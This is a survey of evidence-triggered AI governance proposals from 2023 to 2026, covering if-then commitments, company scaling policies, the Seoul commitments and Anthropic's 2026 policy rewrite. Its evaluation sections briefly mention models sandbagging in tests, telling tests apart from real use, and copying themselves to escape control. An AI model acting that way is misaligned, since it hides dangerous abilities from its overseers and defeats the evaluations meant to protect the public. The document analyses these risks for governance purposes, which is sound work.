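# Evidence-triggered positions on international AI governance, 2023–2026

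## What it means to make AI rules depend on evidence

International AI governance consists of the rules, agreements and institutions through which states and companies try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Holders of the evidence-triggered position believe that costly limits on AI should take effect when specified evidence of danger appears, and that governments and companies should prepare in advance. They stand between people who want to halt frontier AI development now and people who want no new rules for it. The position took shape after 2023 in company policies, scientists' statements and treaty proposals.

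### The choice in 2023

The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the labs did not pause quickly, the Institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

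Fortune (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, thought a pause on AI development was "a terrible idea". Ng pointed to new uses of AI in education, healthcare and food, saw no realistic way to enforce a pause without governments, and considered a government pause "awful innovation policy". The investor Marc Andreessen went further that June, arguing in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation with a fellow partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the free market should decide the future of AI. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted companies to build AI aggressively without government interference, but also wanted governments and business to work together on the risks.

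The pause letter quoted an OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." Ng and Andreessen saw no such point approaching. Neither answer gave much help to a government that thought grave danger possible but unproven, because it needed to know how to recognise the point when it came and what to do in the meantime.

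### Four questions

An evidence-triggered proposal is definite only to the extent that it specifies what the trigger is, who judges whether it has occurred, what follows, and what people must build beforehand.

A trigger is the finding or event that puts an agreed measure into effect. In most proposals, it is a result from evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has a specified capability, specified protections must be in place, with a delay if they are not. The capability, chosen in advance, is called the tripwire capability, and might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. An incident can also be a trigger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical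 future in which states shut down and delete every copy of a dangerous AI system, then treat the episode as a "warning shot" of larger problems.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which rules apply. Proposed and enacted figures vary widely, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) show in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, their review of treaty proposals. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, President Biden's 2023 executive order (which President Trump revoked in January 2025) required reports above 10²⁶, and drafters of international agreements have proposed first thresholds as low as 10²¹. These thresholds trigger rules based on a model's size, which does not show that the model is dangerous, so they work best as a filter for deciding which models need evaluation. The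 filter is imperfect because it counts only training computation, and developers can now also improve a model by using more computation when it generates answers, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

If AI rules depend on evidence, someone has to judge that evidence. Developers know their models best, but a finding of danger may delay their own product. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, can give a second opinion. Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and others have set them up, and some have since been renamed. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British one, now the AI Security Institute, has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. States could instead appoint an international council of experts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier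 AI*, argues that governments may weigh mass unemployment against catastrophe differently from the council, or may be more or less cautious, and will then see its verdict as a loss of sovereignty.

The response can range from tighter security around a model to a halt on all development above some limit, and it can be voluntary or binding. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, but a binding duty has the force of law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mixes the two. Signing it is voluntary, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), developers may use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act, and those who do not sign must show this in some other way.

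Preparation covers everything that must already work when the evidence arrives: reliable tests, inspectors with access, ways to check a rival's restraint, and a legal text that governments have already negotiated. Part of preparation is gathering information. The EU Code requires developers to estimate when they might build a model beyond the highest risk tier, so that authorities can plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. Preparation is the easiest part to neglect because it costs money before any danger has appeared.

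### Three arrangements under one name

People who say AI rules should follow the evidence may mean any of three arrangements, which bind governments and companies to very different degrees.

Parties can agree now on an obligation that takes effect only if a specified trigger occurs. If-then commitments have this form, and the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give states a version of it. The form is attractive because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same text. The Carnegie primer explains that those who expect the capability soon will expect real protection, while those who expect it very late or never will expect the commitment to require little beyond testing. The drawback is that the parties must describe the danger before they have seen it.

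Alternatively, governments can build institutions now and leave the rules for later. The ozone treaties are the usual precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up cooperation and research without binding cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added the cuts two years later. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which advocates a halt, starts with transparency and confidence-building and works up to full restrictions, partly because the political will for those does not yet exist. But an institution without agreed rules may find the danger and have no power to act on it.

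The loosest arrangement delays legislation until there is evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Governor Gavin Newsom of California appealed to "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. Casado wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. British governments have made a related case for gathering evidence before legislating. This arrangement counts as evidence-triggered only if its supporters also say what evidence they are waiting for and prepare for its arrival. Otherwise, opponents of regulation can delay it indefinitely by asking for more studies.

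Casper and colleagues recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies did this for decades. That history is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish whether the evidence on AI is too thin. More usefully, they distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. Without such rules, governments may wait a long time for it. Critics might object that paperwork burdens developers and opens the way to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to do much of this, and that heavier rules would follow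 only if the information persuaded policymakers. In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against fifteen process measures and found that the EU had nine fully in place, while the United Kingdom had only its AI institute.

### Who has to prove what

All three arrangements depend on who bears the burden of proof. Either someone must show that AI is dangerous before a government restricts it, or a developer must show that it is safe before a government allows it. The pause letter put the burden on developers, saying that powerful systems should be built "only once we are confident" that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* did the same, calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. When developers bear the burden, evidence still matters,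 but as grounds for lifting a restriction that already applies.

Scholefield and colleagues describe the same split among researchers. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger and so recommends tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are, because the developer then goes ahead if the burden is to prove danger but waits if it is to prove safety.

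Measurement is a problem for conditions that relax limits as well as for triggers that impose them. Finke, who studies the conditions for relaxing limits already in force, wants a condition to be accurate, so that it tracks the real risk, and verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether the parties have met it. These two aims conflict because progress in safety research is hard to measure unambiguously. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy the letter of the condition regardless of its purpose, just as a company facing a trigger has an incentive to stay just below it on paper.

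### Warning time and response time

Waiting for evidence is safe only if governments still have enough time to respond once the evidence appears. Let W be the time from when the evidence appears to the last moment when action can still prevent the harm, and let R be the time governments need to put the response into effect. Waiting works when R is no greater than W.

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence gives 6 months' warning. A treaty that takes 24 months from scratch would arrive 18 months too late. If governments had already negotiated the treaty, trained inspectors and agreed on tests, it would take 3 months and arrive with 3 months to spare. But this assumes that everyone accepts the evidence on the day it appears. The choice of who judges whether the trigger has occurred matters as much as the choice of trigger, because if governments spent 4 months arguing about it, the total,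 R, would rise to 7 months and the prepared treaty would also be too late.

Twenty-four months is quick by historical standards. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the intervals for earlier weapons. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, the Geneva Protocol banned their use in 1925, and a comprehensive convention followed only in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first nuclear attack. These figures probably overstate how long frightened governments would need, since the negotiators had no fixed deadline. Still, Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

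Warning time can also shrink as a pause goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers, one of them six months behind the other. Both stop advancing, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a side that cheats can move faster the longer the pause has lasted. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. After two years it would need 5.74 months, so a response that takes six months would come too late. In Gan's example, the two sides can sustain the agreement only while the catch-up time exceeds 6.89 months, which it does until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism itself requires only that computing power keeps growing and that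 the parties leave it available for a breakout.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Evaluations can raise false alarms or miss real dangers. Testers may raise a false alarm because a model has memorised similar problems, or because the test is easier than the real task. For example, a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help anyone build a weapon. Testers may miss a danger because they prompted the model poorly or gave it too few tools. Models can also underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

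Another invented case shows how these errors interact with preparation. Of 100 new models, 20 would cause serious harm unless governments acted. Evaluators can choose a strict test, which raises an alarm only on strong evidence, or a sensitive one, which also responds to weaker evidence. Every correct alarm gives 6 months' warning.

| | Strict test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models detected, of 20 | 15 | 18 |
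| False alarms, of 80 harmless models | 8 | 24 |
| Harms with the 3-month treaty | 5 | 2 |
| Harms with the 24-month treaty | 20 | 20 |

Better detection prevents no additional harms with the slow treaty. With the fast one, the sensitive test prevents three more harms but leads to sixteen more needless restrictions. That trade is worthwhile if one harm is more than about five times as bad as one needless restriction. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the damage from delay in complex systems often multiplies, while the damage from early action often only adds up, which would favour the sensitive test. The argument is persuasive for modest measures such as extra safeguards on a model, but weaker for an international halt, which could itself cause damage that spreads widely.

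False alarms also do political damage that the table leaves out. More than half of the sensitive test's alarms are false, and governments that have repeatedly imposed needless restrictions may take longer to believe the next warning, which would increase the response time. The safety buffer in the Carnegie primer involves the same trade-off. Protections start when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present, which gives more warning but makes false alarms more likely.

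A missed warning is worse for the evidence-triggered position because it cuts the warning time to zero. A treaty would then come too late whether it took 3 months or 24, and only measures already in force could help. This is the strongest argument for a halt, and it gets stronger as tests become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The table assumes a constant error rate, but if this skill grows with general ability, evaluators will miss the most in the most capable models, where a miss would do the most harm.

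## Company safety policies and the Seoul commitments, 2023–2024

The first if-then commitments on frontier AI came from companies. In 2023 ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised several developers on what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy sets out what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections. It also sets out when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models, or making them more capable, until those protections improve.

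METR gave the example of a model that can guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for biological weapons. If the developer cannot stop users from getting such help, it must withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it cannot protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) from theft, it must secure them as well as it can and stop developing further models with that ability. METR thought adequate protections for some abilities, such as automating AI research, might require major scientific advances, and it suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause in those cases.

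METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. It warned that this would work only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", and admitted that nobody knew whether they could be. It also suggested an exception that would let a developer keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably risky and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

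METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. Paul Christiano, who came up with much of the idea of responsible scaling policies, likewise argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that they made a pause more likely if protections fell behind, but could not replace regulation.

### The first three frameworks

Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September, a week before METR published its explanation. The company borrowed graded levels from the biosafety rules for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, and placed its models at the time at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars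 in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks.

Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model, and compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

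OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. In the weapons category, a "medium" model gave meaningful help to existing experts, a "high" one enabled someone with an introductory biology course to create a threat, and a "critical" one enabled anyone to do so. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards. It could keep developing a model that scored high, but not one that scored critical.

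OpenAI called these levels speculative. In the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, one early reader welcomed the structure but feared that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. It listed "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, with possible protections for each. If a model came close to a level before the protections were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise testing. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Google DeepMind had listed capabilities and security levels without committing to a particular security level for any capability.

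The companies chose similar tripwire capabilities but attached different consequences to them. Anthropic required stronger security before it trained a model with dangerous capabilities, however well that model refused harmful requests. OpenAI's limits on deployment and development depended on the risk that remained after safeguards, so it could release a very capable model if it judged the safeguards good enough. Google DeepMind left itself the most discretion. In every case, the company that wanted to release the model also decided whether it had reached a tripwire.

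### From Bletchley to Seoul

Before the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their policies on several safety practices, including "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic responded with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and urged all frontier developers to adopt similar ones.

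At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. They wanted governments to write rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Until such rules existed, they asked major companies to make detailed if-then commitments, tied to specified red-line capabilities and open to independent scrutiny. METR also saw company commitments as a step towards law.

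The next day, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Those without a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. More companies joined later.

The full text, a preamble followed by eight numbered paragraphs, is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the preamble, the commitments are voluntary, and each company may change its approach as the science develops, provided it publicly explains why.

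- **Paragraph I** asks companies to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They should consider outside evaluations, again as appropriate.
- **Paragraph II** contains the trigger. Each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models come to them. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations.
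- **Paragraph III** asks each company to explain how it will keep risks within its thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights.
- **Paragraph IV** contains the response. A company that reaches a threshold may continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation can achieve this.
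- **Paragraphs V and VI** deal with preparation. Companies must keep improving their tests and safeguards, and assign staff and resources to the work.
- **Paragraphs VII and VIII** concern transparency. Companies publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They also explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, if they do at all.

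Paragraph IV is a real pause clause, and companies from rival countries signed it. What it requires depends on the threshold, and Tech Monitor reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. Suppose two companies with different thresholds build models that can help a novice make a known pathogen but cannot help an expert design a new one, and neither company can find an adequate safeguard. The company that set its threshold at helping the novice must stop, while the one that set it at helping the expert may continue without breaking its commitment. Each company also chooses its own tests and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty.

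Governments could not fill these gaps because they had no shared thresholds to offer the companies. Ministers at Seoul agreed to work on proposals about severe risks to discuss before the French summit. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), issued by the leaders, lists ten countries and the European Union. China is not among them, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had signed the company commitments. Companies that consulted their home governments could therefore receive different advice about which risks were intolerable.

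### Who published, and who complied

Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's (2026) analysis for the research organisation GovAI. On that count, at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had none more than a year after the deadline.

Williams and Freund write that the frameworks that did appear served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for advanced models. METR had hoped for this, since it saw company policies as practice for regulation. But legislators have mostly copied the requirement that companies have a framework. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea for these policies and later joined Anthropic, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that no jurisdiction has come close to requiring a pause in specified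 circumstances.

The most thorough compliance study covers the earlier commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on each, using what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

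A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures, so the scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Even so, weight security is one of the main protections in the if-then policies, and outsiders could not tell whether most of these companies had it. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the White House commitments, which included no way to monitor compliance. The Seoul text has the same weakness, although it commits companies to publishing more.

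In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company had replaced one set of tasks without updating the policy, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer. It judged that none of this had materially affected safety, which is plausible for a delay of three days. It responded partly by loosening the rules, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. There may have been good technical reasons for that, since rushing makes tests worse, but the same company had found the breach, assessed its seriousness and rewritten the rule.

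### How the pause clauses changed

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* stated that the company's original limits on deployment and development still applied. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* replaced those limits and reduced the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical capability. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and at Critical it also needs them during development. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

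Anthropic revised its policy in smaller steps before rewriting it. In October 2024 it changed self-copying from a trigger for stronger protections to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing, because it no longer thought the ability as first defined required ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each new level in advance. In May 2025 it narrowed ASL-3 security so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

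Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The table traces the pause clause and its exceptions from the first version of the policy to the July 2026 revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals go ahead without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay deployment | Loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
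| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy | May lower safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Publish the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them | No general promise to delay |

The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. The policy now treats security strong enough to stop most state attackers from stealing model weights as a recommendation to the industry.

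Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor, for as long as the lead lasts. It will also delay if all relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. It can still pause at other times.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Issuepedia, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

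An invented example illustrates this argument. Three companies can each release a model that terrorists could misuse. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one company releases its model, 11 per cent if two do and 12 per cent if all three do, because the attackers need only one unguarded model. A company that expects both rivals to go ahead can reduce the risk by just 1 point if it holds back, but all three could reduce it by 12 points if they held back together. Each company can therefore defend its own release while the total risk stays high. The argument is weaker where the risks add up, as they might if each company's model could escape control independently. A company that held back would then remove most of the risk from its own model.

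Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives more weight to another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause alone, perhaps for years, since he saw no other way to secure model weights against state attackers in time. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

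Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" between being unable to show that risk is low and being able to show that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons misuse was low, yet nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. METR had assumed that a company invoking its escape clause could point to an immediate danger and so rouse governments. Karnofsky now thinks that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. This is a serious problem for the evidence-triggered position in general, because a trigger sensitive enough to protect people may be reached before the evidence is strong enough to persuade anyone else to act.

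Karnofsky believes that without something very like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) on weapons questions. The policy helped, he says, by giving many separate teams a single public target. In his account, ambitious but achievable goals had this effect, while distant ones mostly distorted planning. Karnofsky is an insider who had argued for the change, but he is unusually specific about the drawbacks.

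Critics object more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on Anthropic's commitments and that breaking them will make future coordination between companies and governments harder. He points out that the 2024 exception applied when a rival had passed a danger threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to pass one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

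Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for people thinking it had bound itself. Mowshowitz thinks it is more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models the company uses only internally. But they warn that other companies may copy the retreat without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. A Risk Report must get outside review only if the trust that oversees the company's mission requests it, or if the report both covers a model past the AI-research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*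 (2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft and told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

The new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, so the company should be more candid in its findings. In most circumstances, though, Anthropic now has to respond to such a finding with an explanation, and it needs approval from the board and the trust if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul text, in which Anthropic and the other signatories promised to stop if they could not keep risk below their own thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do.

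## The Carnegie proposal for if-then commitments

Companies wrote the first if-then commitments. In September 2024, Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer for the Carnegie Endowment that explained the idea to a wider audience and proposed the same structure to governments and regulators. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He was married to the president of Anthropic and through that marriage had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He began working full-time at Anthropic in January 2025.

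Karnofsky wrote his own example because he wanted one free of the commercial and legal aims that shape company policies. The example is precise enough to compare with later evidence.

### The worked tripwire

The danger in Karnofsky's example is an AI model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. If such a model were generally available, anyone who wanted to make one of these weapons could get expert advice.

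Karnofsky's tripwire is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes to the Carnegie Endowment primer, he describes an actor who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. He gives more than 10 per cent as an example of a substantial chance. He leaves the threshold for catastrophe open but offers Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference.

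Company policies at the time had no threshold this definite. Google DeepMind's was a model "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and OpenAI's was "meaningfully improved assistance". People can keep disagreeing about whether help is significant, but with a figure of 10 per cent they at least know what result would settle the matter. The figures are still choices, and changing them changes which models reach the tripwire. An actor with a year and $200,000 might succeed with help from a weaker model, so if the threshold assumed a larger budget, a weaker model could reach it.

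If a model has this ability, its developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot provide both protections should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. Neither protection is enough alone, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. To check the first protection, Karnofsky suggested that a dedicated team try to break it and certify it only if the team fails.

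The same logic implies that developers must not publish the weights of a model past the tripwire, but Karnofsky did not go that far. He thought some risks might justify tighter security at companies without justifying the loss of open models' large benefits.

### From the ideal experiment to the cheap test

In the ideal experiment, researchers would recruit determined people without relevant expertise, give them money, time, equipment and the model, and tell them to make and release the weapon. A comparison group would get everything except the model. If both groups succeeded equally often, the model would not be adding to the danger. Researchers cannot run this experiment, so Karnofsky used it as the starting point for tests that they can run.

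One step down, participants attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but use a harmless substitute. These trials are still slow and expensive. On the next step down, a human expert plays a future AI and advises participants by text message. Researchers can learn where advice helps most and turn the transcripts into automatic tests, though they learn nothing about any existing model. They may also learn whether the threat is realistic. The bottom step consists of written questions about chemistry and biology, which made up most of the testing in 2024.

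A poor score on an easy test is reassuring, since a model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, but a good score proves little because guiding the novice is much harder. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published three months after the primer, Karnofsky (2024) warned that as models improved, easy tests would give neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. He wanted developers to prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passed one might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way left to check, so he thought developers should assume a strong possibility that the model had the ability and act accordingly.

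The safety buffer gives developers time to act before a model reaches the tripwire. In its 2023 policy, which Karnofsky cites in the notes to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. It set the alarm level so that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that passed the alarm level just after one test would have at most four times that level's effective compute at the next, still about a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level. This calculation holds only if abilities grow smoothly with compute and testers draw out everything the model can do.

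### Why people who disagree might sign

Karnofsky expected people to accept the same commitment even if they disagreed about when dangerous capabilities would arrive. To illustrate his argument and one of its weaknesses, suppose the protections cost 100 units. They prevent 500 units of harm if the model has the dangerous capability, and none otherwise. Testing costs 2 units. Three people put the chance that the model has the capability at 80, 10 and 1 per cent.

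| Chance of the capability | Expected harm prevented | Cost of protecting now | Expected cost of the if-then promise | The same, with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 100 | 82 | 84 |
| 10% | 50 | 100 | 12 | 21 |
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 3 | 13 |

Only the first person would choose protections now, but all three gain from the if-then promise. In the last column, the test also raises an alarm in one in ten cases where the capability is absent. This raises the sceptic's expected cost to 13 units for a benefit of 5, so the sceptic drops out. A wide safety buffer makes false alarms more likely, so it tends to drive away the people the conditional form was meant to attract.

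The argument also applies only to disagreement about timing. A person who thinks the protections would prevent less than 100 units of harm will reject the promise no matter how soon the capability arrives.

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that broad agreement on pausing under certain conditions would make well-designed regulation easier to get. In 2026, a critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that policymakers had shown even less appetite for conditional rules than for direct ones. Karnofsky replied that he had seen roughly no appetite for rules that would slow AI down immediately, but conceded that political will for slowing AI as much as safety requires had fallen well short of his hopes.

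### Limits and the escape clause

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also expected dangerous capabilities to become cheaper, which would bring in developers who had made no promises. He therefore argued in the Carnegie Endowment primer that regulation, and probably international coordination, would be needed to set stricter rules than developers would choose for themselves.

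Karnofsky also accepted that nobody can completely rule out a capability, because a new prompt, tool or training method may bring it out. Some people who think the risk is huge and imminent will find no buffer wide enough. Others, who doubt that anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's drawbacks against its benefits in advance, will think any protection premature. If-then commitments also suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents, for which he thought it might be best to notice problems and react. His most serious caveat was that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be ready to contain them.

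Karnofsky suggested an escape clause to address careless rivals. A company could stop following its commitment if a developer that was not following it came close to building a more capable model. METR's exception was narrower, since it applied only if rivals were scaling dangerously and the company had tried everything else.

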